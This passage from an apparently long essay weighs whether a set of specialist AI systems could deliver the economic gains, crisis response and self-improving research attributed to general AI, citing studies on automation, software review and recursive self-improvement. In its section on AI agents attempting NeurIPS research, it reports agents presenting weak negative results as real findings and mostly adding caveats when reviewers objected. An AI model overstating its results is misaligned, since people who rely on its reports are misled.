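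Automation also makes the remaining person's work more valuable. Before automation, raising one task from 0.95 to 1 adds about 3 percentage points to the product's value. Afterwards, the same improvement in the tenth task adds 5. The economist David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), makes this point about automation in general.

Computers provide some evidence that real economies have weak links. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti note that one would expect this if σ is below 1, because the price of computing then falls faster than its use grows.

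Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, and by one calculation, making it infinitely productive would raise output by only about 2%, even if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, were 0.5. If machines took over half of all paid human work, worth a third of the economy, and did it with infinite productivity, output would rise by 18% at σ = 0.3. These figures are low partly because the calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so the freed workers add nothing elsewhere.

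Their historical estimates are more directly relevant to a breadth-only portfolio. The estimates assume that machines kept improving after 1950 but never took over another task from people. In the main estimate, US private businesses would have lost at least 87% of their growth in total factor productivity, the output growth that extra workers and capital don't explain. At σ = 0.1, the loss is at least 57%.

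The 87% depends on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks businesses had automated, and by when. If automation was actually half as fast, the minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth. They also warn that their numbers are preliminary.

Even if the estimate is right, it is evidence against relying on a fixed set of machine skills, but not against relying on narrow machines. Combine harvesters, payroll programs and welding robots each do a narrow range of tasks, and productivity kept growing after 1950 because people kept inventing new machines like these. That growth required generality, but the generality of the people inventing the machines was sufficient.

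The last tasks may not make much difference for a long time. In a simulation that continues past trends, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and until then it hardly matters whether machines will eventually do everything or always leave 3% of tasks to people. If machines throughout the economy improved as fast as computers have, growth would approach 10% a year by 2040. In that scenario, by about 2060, the last 3% would determine whether growth became explosive or eventually slowed.

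Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to different beliefs about weak links. Bayesian Investor, in the critical blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come sooner than Jones does and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and others in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

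In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring forward its dangers, because a product needs every link to work and an attacker needs to break only one. A system that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to the economy but still help someone hack the financial system.

### From under 1% to explosive growth

Forecasts of AI's economic effects differ enormously, in large part because they assume very different values of s. One of the lowest comes from Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, who multiplies three numbers:

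20% × 23% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI could affect about 20% of American work, weighted by wages. He assumes businesses could profitably hand over 23% of that work within ten years, with an average cost saving of 14.4%. Total factor productivity would then rise by at most 0.66% over the decade, and output by about 1%. He lowers the productivity figure to 0.53% because some tasks depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success for AI to learn from.

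On these assumptions, AI takes over less than 5% of all work. Even if it did that work for nothing, the 1/(1 − s) limit would cap the gain at about 5%. The estimate of savings comes from experiments with early chatbots, and current models can do much more. The result is the product of the three numbers, so doubling each would make it eight times as large, or 5.3%. Acemoglu also leaves out a transformation of science, which he considers unlikely within ten years. Jones and Tonetti cite a reply by Aghion and Bunel, who changed some of his inputs and got 0.7 percentage points of extra growth every year, instead of less than 0.1.

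Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, expect far more. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* starts from the estimate that 1% more labour raises American output by about 0.6%. If AI could do human work generally, companies could add labour by building machines and reinvest the extra output in building more. The researchers think growth could eventually be ten or more times faster than today. They put less weight on scientific research, which they estimate accounts for only a fifth of recent growth in output per worker. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

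Their emphasis on ordinary work seems to favour a broad portfolio of specialised systems, since a system can process invoices without being able to learn chemistry. But they expect the fastest growth only once AI can replace almost all labour, including work that is hard to specify. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for just 6 of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, while the others involved work such as handling tissue samples and directing studies. They also expect a long period in which AI surpasses people at some of the tasks a job requires but not at others. The limit on partial automation would still apply during that period, so their view is compatible with modest gains at first.

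### Tasks too rare for a specialist

Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and others, who estimated that automating the other 77% of the tasks AI could affect would cost more than it saved. If all the tasks AI could affect were worth automating, with the same average saving, Acemoglu's estimate would rise from 0.66% to 2.9%. The cost of building and adapting systems can therefore limit automation even where the technology works.

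Suppose a specialist costs $1 million to build and saves 50 cents per use. It pays for itself only after 2 million uses. A large payment company might read that many receipts in a day, but an industry that needs to classify a certain type of customs document 20,000 times a year would need a century to recover the money.

A general model can spread its development cost over many tasks. Setting it up for the customs documents might cost $2,000, mostly for writing instructions and testing the results. If its higher running cost reduces the saving to 30 cents a use, it recovers the setup cost after about 6,700 uses, or four months. The specialist becomes the better investment only above about 5 million uses, when its lower running cost makes up for the cost of building it.

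How much output this affects depends on how much work consists of rare tasks. Imagine an economy with 100,000 tasks that all take equally long. During the lifetime of an AI system, people need the most common task a billion times, the next most common half a billion times, the one after that a third of a billion times, and so on. The frequencies of words in a language follow roughly this pattern. If each use of a specialist saves 50 cents, the results are:

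| Cost of each specialist | Uses needed to pay for it | Tasks worth automating | Share of all work | Limit on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2 million | 500 | 56% | 2.3 times |
| $100,000 | 200,000 | 5,000 | 75% | 4.0 times |
| $10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 94% | 17 times |

The general model would be worth using for all 100,000 tasks, since people need even the rarest one 10,000 times. If it could do them all well enough, human labour would no longer limit output in this example. Specialist models costing $1 million each would leave 44% of the work to people, even though engineers know how to automate all of it.

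Finding the right tool for a rare task also takes time. An office worker who deals with an unusual form twice a year may take longer to find a specialist tool than to fill in the form by hand, but can describe the form to a general model in a sentence.

### Running costs, and specialists made from general models

General models can be expensive to run when people use them heavily. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a software company that let its developers use AI without spending limits. Average monthly spending per developer on the coding tool Claude Code rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Spending per pull request (a proposed change to a program's code) rose from very roughly $1.60 to $19. The rise partly reflects wider use, since the tool was still new to the company in July 2025.

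At $19 per pull request, a general model is still cheap if it saves a developer an hour. But if 500 developers each submit 44 pull requests a month, a specialist that did the same work for a tenth of the cost would save about $380,000 a month. That would pay for a $1 million specialist in under three months if the work were all one task. In practice, programming a billing system and a mobile game may require different specialists, each with fewer uses over which to recover its cost.

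Belova and colleagues expect their proposed societies of small models to use orders of magnitude less energy per query than large general models, because only the relevant specialists would run. Some could run on a phone. This is a strong argument for common tasks, since saving even one cent per use is worth $10 million over a billion uses.

Distillation offers some of the advantages of both kinds of system. Developers train a small model on examples or answers produced by a large one, and the small model can then do one job cheaply. If distillation cut the cost of building a specialist from $1 million to $10,000, the limit in the table would rise from 2.3 to 17 times current output.

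A portfolio made this way still depends on generality, because the company needs the general model to make each new specialist model. But this arrangement could make generality easier to control, because a few supervised developers could use general models while everyone else used the specialist models they made.

Belova and colleagues would use their knowledge graphs instead, and warn that training on another language model's output often degrades the new model or soon stops improving it. But somebody has to assemble and check each graph, which raises the fixed cost again. The expense may be worthwhile for medicine but not for a rare customs document.

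### Work that is not on the list yet

Economies also create new kinds of work, such as repairing computers or managing a company's social media accounts. A fixed portfolio that covers 95% of work today will cover a smaller share later. If new tasks replace 2% of existing work each year and the portfolio covers none of them, its coverage falls to about 78% after ten years. The limit on output then falls from 20 times the original level to about 4.5.

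If engineers can automate new tasks, the outcome depends mostly on how long they take. If they eventually automate 95% of new work as well, the limit is about 9.4 with a delay of three years, 14.5 with a delay of one year, and 19.4 with a delay of one month. A general system that learned new tasks within a month would therefore have a large advantage over engineers who took three years, but only a modest one over engineers who took a year.

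Some economists treat new work as an addition to the list of tasks, but Jones and Tonetti keep the list fixed and treat innovations as new ways of doing old tasks. On this view, farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. A portfolio could then have a permanent list of tasks, but it would still need new machines, because even an excellent machine for the old method could not carry out the new one.

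For workers, it also matters who does the new tasks. Acemoglu argues, as he did in earlier work with Pascual Restrepo, that better wages and larger productivity gains will probably depend on new tasks for people. He doesn't know what those tasks will be. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* quotes him asking, "Where will the new tasks for humans with generative AI come from?" If a general system could learn new tasks as quickly as people, it might take them over before many people had been hired to do them. Because a portfolio of specialist systems would be slower to take on new work, total output would probably be lower than with a general system, but workers might receive more of it.

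New work can also be harmful. Acemoglu includes deepfakes and manipulative advertising among the new tasks AI creates. In a calculation he calls very speculative, AI appears to raise output by 2% while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of their consumption. Losing the ability to do some new tasks would therefore not harm society.

### More code but few more releases

Software development provides the best measurements so far of what happens when AI speeds up only part of a job. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work unsupervised, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They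 recorded 180% more commits, which are saved sets of changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. At that value, even unlimited code would lead to only a limited number of additional releases. They also found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they checked, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. Either the extra apps were poor or people needed more time to discover them. The data don't include software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

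He and colleagues describe one of these human stages at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. Among active developers, the average rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may have caused only part of this increase, and a more conservative estimate of its effect is 46%.

Other developers normally review each pull request before it becomes part of the product. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%.

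Quality did not obviously suffer, since developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, but this measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain. Other studies also suggest that review is under pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that regular contributors to open-source AI projects submitted a median of 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Human review was less common for AI-written changes by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but that gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

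Estimates of how much AI speeds up programming are uncertain. METR (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers by 20%. When it repeated the experiment with newer tools, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR considers the new results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit.

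### Would generality remove the bottlenecks?

The agents in these studies already run on general models, and that was not enough to turn all the extra code into finished products. Whether more generality would help depends on the bottleneck. Code review is a fairly well-defined task with millions of past examples, so a specialist system could probably do much of it. The company studied by He and colleagues relieved the pressure on reviewers partly through automated review and partly by accepting less human scrutiny, and the latter requires no advance in AI.

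Work on older code may be a better case for generality. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories the company had created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may explain some of the difference. But old programs often reflect decisions that nobody wrote down, and a system that gradually learned and remembered them could be more useful than one that started afresh with each change. Generality may also help in deciding which product to build, since that may require combining knowledge of customers, technology and the market.

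Some bottlenecks would remain even with AGI. People have only so much time to try new apps, however good AI becomes at programming. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that seem likely to stay with people for decades, including calming a patient with dementia during a confused night, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. Robots with better hands might help with the first, but many parents will want a person in the classroom, and spectators mostly want to watch people play.

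### What a broad portfolio would keep

A broad portfolio of specialist systems would keep most of the savings on common, stable tasks such as processing payments, translating routine documents and inspecting products on an assembly line. It might even increase them, because specialist systems are cheaper to run. If these systems did 80% of all work at negligible cost and the freed workers moved to the remaining 20%, output per person in the United States could, by the simplest formula, rise from about $90,000 a year to $450,000. That would satisfy many people's idea of abundance without requiring any system to learn an unfamiliar domain by itself.

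Beyond that point, the portfolio would have much more trouble delivering the growth that optimists expect. Most of the remaining work would be rare tasks, new tasks, and tasks that depend on knowledge nobody has recorded. Automating each task would save too little to pay for its own specialist, or the task would change before engineers had finished building the specialist. Cheap distillation could recover many of these gains, but only by using a general model to make the specialists. Without a general model, growth could continue as it did after 1950, as fast as people found new tasks for machines to do.

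## Could a fixed set of systems meet unforeseen problems and improve AI itself?

When new work appears gradually, people have time to find or build machines for it. But some problems do most of their damage before anyone can build a specialized system, and sometimes nobody knows which kind to build. The argument from unforeseen problems is that only a general system could respond in time.

### A new virus and a hole in the ozone layer

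A fixed set of systems can often deal with an unforeseen problem if it is a new instance of a known kind. SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, was new when Chinese scientists published its genome in January 2020, but its proteins are chains of amino acids like any others, so DeepMind could use AlphaFold to predict their structures without redesigning it. In March, DeepMind released predictions for several of the virus's less-studied proteins, whose structures nobody had yet determined. One of AlphaFold's predictions from that year, for a protein called ORF3a, agreed well with the structure that experimenters later found.

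The practical benefit was probably small. DeepMind warned that no experiment had verified the first predictions, and the leading vaccines targeted the spike protein, whose structure was already known from experiments. Still, the example shows that a narrow system can handle an event its makers did not foresee, as long as the event involves a type of problem they anticipated.

The hole in the ozone layer was a new kind of problem. In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1970s. Chemists had warned for a decade that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. But their models predicted a slow, modest loss, not a deep hole over Antarctica every spring. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but the software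 that processed its data flagged them as probable errors.

Atmospheric models had left out the chemistry needed to explain the Antarctic ozone hole. In 1986, Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed that chlorine compounds react on the surfaces of particles in icy polar winter clouds, and measurements in Antarctica supported the idea. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987.

Even with an excellent ozone sensor and an excellent model of reactions between gases, a fixed set of systems from 1980 could not have explained the ozone hole. A program that flagged every strange reading would have helped people notice the hole sooner, but someone would still have had to work out the cause. People did that within about two years, so this problem needed generality but not artificial generality.

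One event can pose both kinds of problem. The COVID-19 pandemic raised a familiar question about protein shapes and much less familiar ones about how to run a country's schools for months while pupils were at home.

### What a faster response is worth

If people can eventually build a specialist for the new problem, a general system is valuable for the harm it prevents in the meantime. When harm accumulates at a steady rate, its expected value per year is:

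p × h × (T − t)

Here p is the chance that the problem arises in a given year, and h is the harm it does each month until someone has a remedy. People need T months to understand the problem and build a specialist system that finds a remedy, while a general system needs t months to find one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unfamiliar disease of wheat has a 4% chance of appearing each year and would cost farmers $3 billion a month. Engineers would need nine months to build a specialist that could find a treatment, while a general system could find one in two. The general system is then worth 0.04 × $3 billion × 7, or $840 million a year. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

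| Assumption | Average months saved | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 7 | $840 million |
| General system succeeds only half the time | 3.5 | $420 million |
| Treatments need six months of field trials, and the disease runs its course in ten months | 2 | $240 million |
| Engineers need only three months | 1 | $120 million |

In the example with field trials, the general system's treatment would be ready after eight months, in time to prevent the last two months of losses, while the specialist's would take 15 months, by which time there would be no wheat left to save. The general system's speed therefore helps most when a remedy is quick to test and engineers are slow to build specialists. If engineers had good tools for building specialists, most of this advantage would disappear.

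The example covers one threat, but the same general system could respond to many. With 20 independent threats like this one, it would be worth nearly $17 billion a year. Nobody can estimate p for a problem nobody has thought of, but the number of past surprises gives a rough idea of how many to expect.

The formula also leaves out any danger from the general system. If the system had about a 1 in 1,200 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss would cancel the $840 million.

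### Large brains and adaptable bacteria

Klotz sees general intelligence itself as the danger and argues that it may create threats faster than it removes them. For example, the reasoning that produced modern physics also produced nuclear weapons. *Homo sapiens* took around 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only 10,000 more to develop the means to destroy itself.

The studies of brain size he cites found both benefits and drawbacks. Birds with relatively large brains die at lower rates, perhaps because they cope better with unfamiliar conditions. But mammals with larger brains face a higher risk of extinction, since they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters and wean their young later. A trait can therefore help an individual and still make its species more vulnerable.

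Klotz also treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. The asteroid impact 66 million years ago led to the extinction of about 76% of species. Survivors tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, and live in burrows or water, and the studies he cites do not include brain size among the traits that helped. Being able to eat many foods is a form of breadth, so this is some evidence that breadth matters more when a disaster leaves no time to learn. But we can learn little from it about general intelligence, because none of the animals could have understood what an asteroid was.

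Klotz thinks the most compelling objection to his view is that an intelligent species might prevent such a disaster, but he calls this speculative. It became somewhat less speculative in 2022, when NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small, harmless asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. He also acknowledges survivorship bias, since we notice horseshoe crabs because they are still here, while countless other species without general intelligence have died out. His argument is a good reason to count the dangers of a general system, but it does not show that specialists would handle a new kind of problem as well.

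A different objection is that bacteria adapt extremely well without being general. Suppose one bacterium in 100 million happens to have a mutation that protects it from a new antibiotic. In a population of 10 billion, about 100 survive, and their descendants soon replace the rest. The population has adapted by losing 99.999999% of its members, without any individual learning anything.

Evolution can build on its own earlier steps. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started growing 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to feed on citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot do when oxygen is present. Later tests showed that this ability depended on earlier mutations. A process can therefore have something like chainable transfer even if nothing in it is generally intelligent, though in this case it took about 15 years.

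The bacteria show that adaptability does not always require a general system. Where failures do little harm and a test can identify the successes, engineers can also have a narrow program try huge numbers of variations. This approach would not have worked for the ozone hole, because there is only one ozone layer to experiment on.

### Where the "last invention" argument needs transfer

Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity, including machine design, would lead to a series of ever better machines and then to the end of human invention. His claim that this ultraintelligent machine would be our last invention is broader than the argument from unforeseen problems, because it covers every later invention.

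The starting point assumes enormous breadth. Chainable transfer becomes relevant in the series of machines that follows, because designing each new machine may require ideas that did not help with the last one. Good (1965) expected this in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, writing that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

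The promise that inventions of every kind will keep improving also requires that what the machines gain by redesigning themselves carry over to medicine, energy and every other field. Otherwise each machine might be better than the last at designing machines but no better at finding cures.

Even a machine that passes on all its skill may not cause an explosion. Suppose the first successor is 50% better than the original, the next is 25% better than that, the next 12.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but no machine is more than about 2.4 times as good as the original. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They argue that full automation need not cause an explosion if new ideas become harder to find or another input, such as computing power, runs short.

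### Could specialised tools automate AI research?

Drexler accepts that AI could speed up its own development but denies that this requires a general agent. He divides AI research into tasks such as inventing training methods, creating benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. He argues that these tasks are only loosely connected and that "none requires universal competence". Specialised tools could take them over one at a time, and progress would accelerate without any single system redesigning itself.

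This is a plausible account of how AI research could become automated, but whether a fixed set of systems could do it depends on what the tools produce. If one tool designs faster chips and another makes existing programs more efficient, every system in the set may run faster and cost less to run. That would improve AI without making the set more general, because it could still do only the tasks on its original list.

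If the tools also define new tasks, collect data for them and train systems to do them, the portfolio is producing its own new systems and is no longer breadth-only. The same is true of Drexler's wider collection of services. His argument therefore counts against needing a single general agent, but not against needing a general ability to develop new skills.

In 2019 he expected people to keep supplying the most original parts of the work for some time, such as fundamentally new designs and new places to search for them. If they do, the portfolio can stay narrow, and its progress will depend partly on how quickly people have ideas.

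### How much of AI research can AI do?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these percentages. In the same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

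Outsiders cannot easily check such claims, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran their own test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the central research questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for experiments, and web access. The researchers who had written the two papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

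The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents chose research directions much like those of the human authors, but they tested their ideas on small datasets that they had made or picked by hand, then presented weak negative results as real findings.

They also managed the projects badly. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They were told to get reviews from other AI systems as they worked, and in dozens of rounds those systems never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers identified many of the faults human reviewers later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats to the text. A second run on one of the questions,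 with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, reproduced nearly all of these failures.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues respond to this possible bias by publishing what they can of the agents' work for others to judge. Developers have since released stronger models.

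Blind peer review, the usual alternative, is also flawed. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, at least one of 20 would be accepted 88% of the time. The few AI-written papers that have passed blind review are therefore weak evidence that agents can do research reliably.

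The companies' figures and the rejected papers may be compatible. Much of the work at an AI company is engineering and improving something measurable, such as the speed of a program, and agents already beat experts at some such tasks. The NeurIPS questions, by contrast, required the agents to decide what would count as an answer. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time. This suggests that models can make good individual decisions and still be poor at running a six-day project.

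This evidence cannot show much generality, because it all comes from one field. A system could lead a quarter of AI research by having many separately trained skills, which would be breadth within that field. The failures are more informative, because an agent that carries on after learning that its approach has failed will build its next step on a mistake. If this happens often, a long chain of transfer is impossible. However, developers might be able to train agents to abandon bad approaches, as they have trained them to write code, and the improvement would then be one more trained skill.

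A better test would give an agent a series of AI research questions that build on each other and, as in the language example, compare its results on the later questions with those of a fresh copy that had not worked on the earlier ones. Repeating the test in chemistry would show whether any ability to build on what it had learned extended beyond AI research.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Good's series of ever better machines also depends on quantities that Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate. They consider whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or more computing power for training. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Progress sustains its own acceleration if:

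return to research × r × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the proportional increase in research productivity from one more point on the index. The return to research is the rate at which algorithms improve divided by the rate at which research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because both have roughly tripled every year. The 6.5 is the number of points models gain when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

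Each extra point thus improves research, which produces 6.5 × r further points. As with R in the branching model, the process sustains itself only if each point produces more than one other, which requires r to be at least 15%.

The best available estimate of r is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they expect r to be rising.

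The conclusion is sensitive to the other numbers. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. Changing only that figure would lower the threshold to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI says that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, and the question is best treated as open.

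The speed of AI progress may not settle the question either. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and it can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. In the paper's model, companies that share their improvements can be self-amplifying as a group even if none of them would be alone. This fits Drexler's view that the acceleration comes from the whole research system.

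An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose that training a model has two stages, each of which uses half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing the computing power for that stage by a factor of ten cuts the total by 45%, and eliminating the stage cuts the total by half. After that, progress depends on the stage that AI cannot improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of brief acceleration a "growth spurt".

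### Faster AI research without a last invention

Self-sustaining acceleration depends only on the capabilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. In principle, then, AI could accelerate its own progress while its usefulness in hospitals or schools improved slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration would probably affect mathematics, software and other fields where a program can check the answer.

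Faster AI research may therefore need only breadth within one field, along with people or tools that can add new skills as the research changes. For AI to be the last invention humans need to make, that progress would also have to reach fields where answers are hard to check and data are scarce.

Narrow progress could still lead to more general AI. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that is optimising only for benchmark scores and finds a way for models to learn from very few examples and keep updating their weights while in use. Such models might retain what they learned in one job and build on it in the next, which current models mostly cannot do without retraining. Specialised research tools would then have produced a general system, perhaps before anyone had decided to build one.
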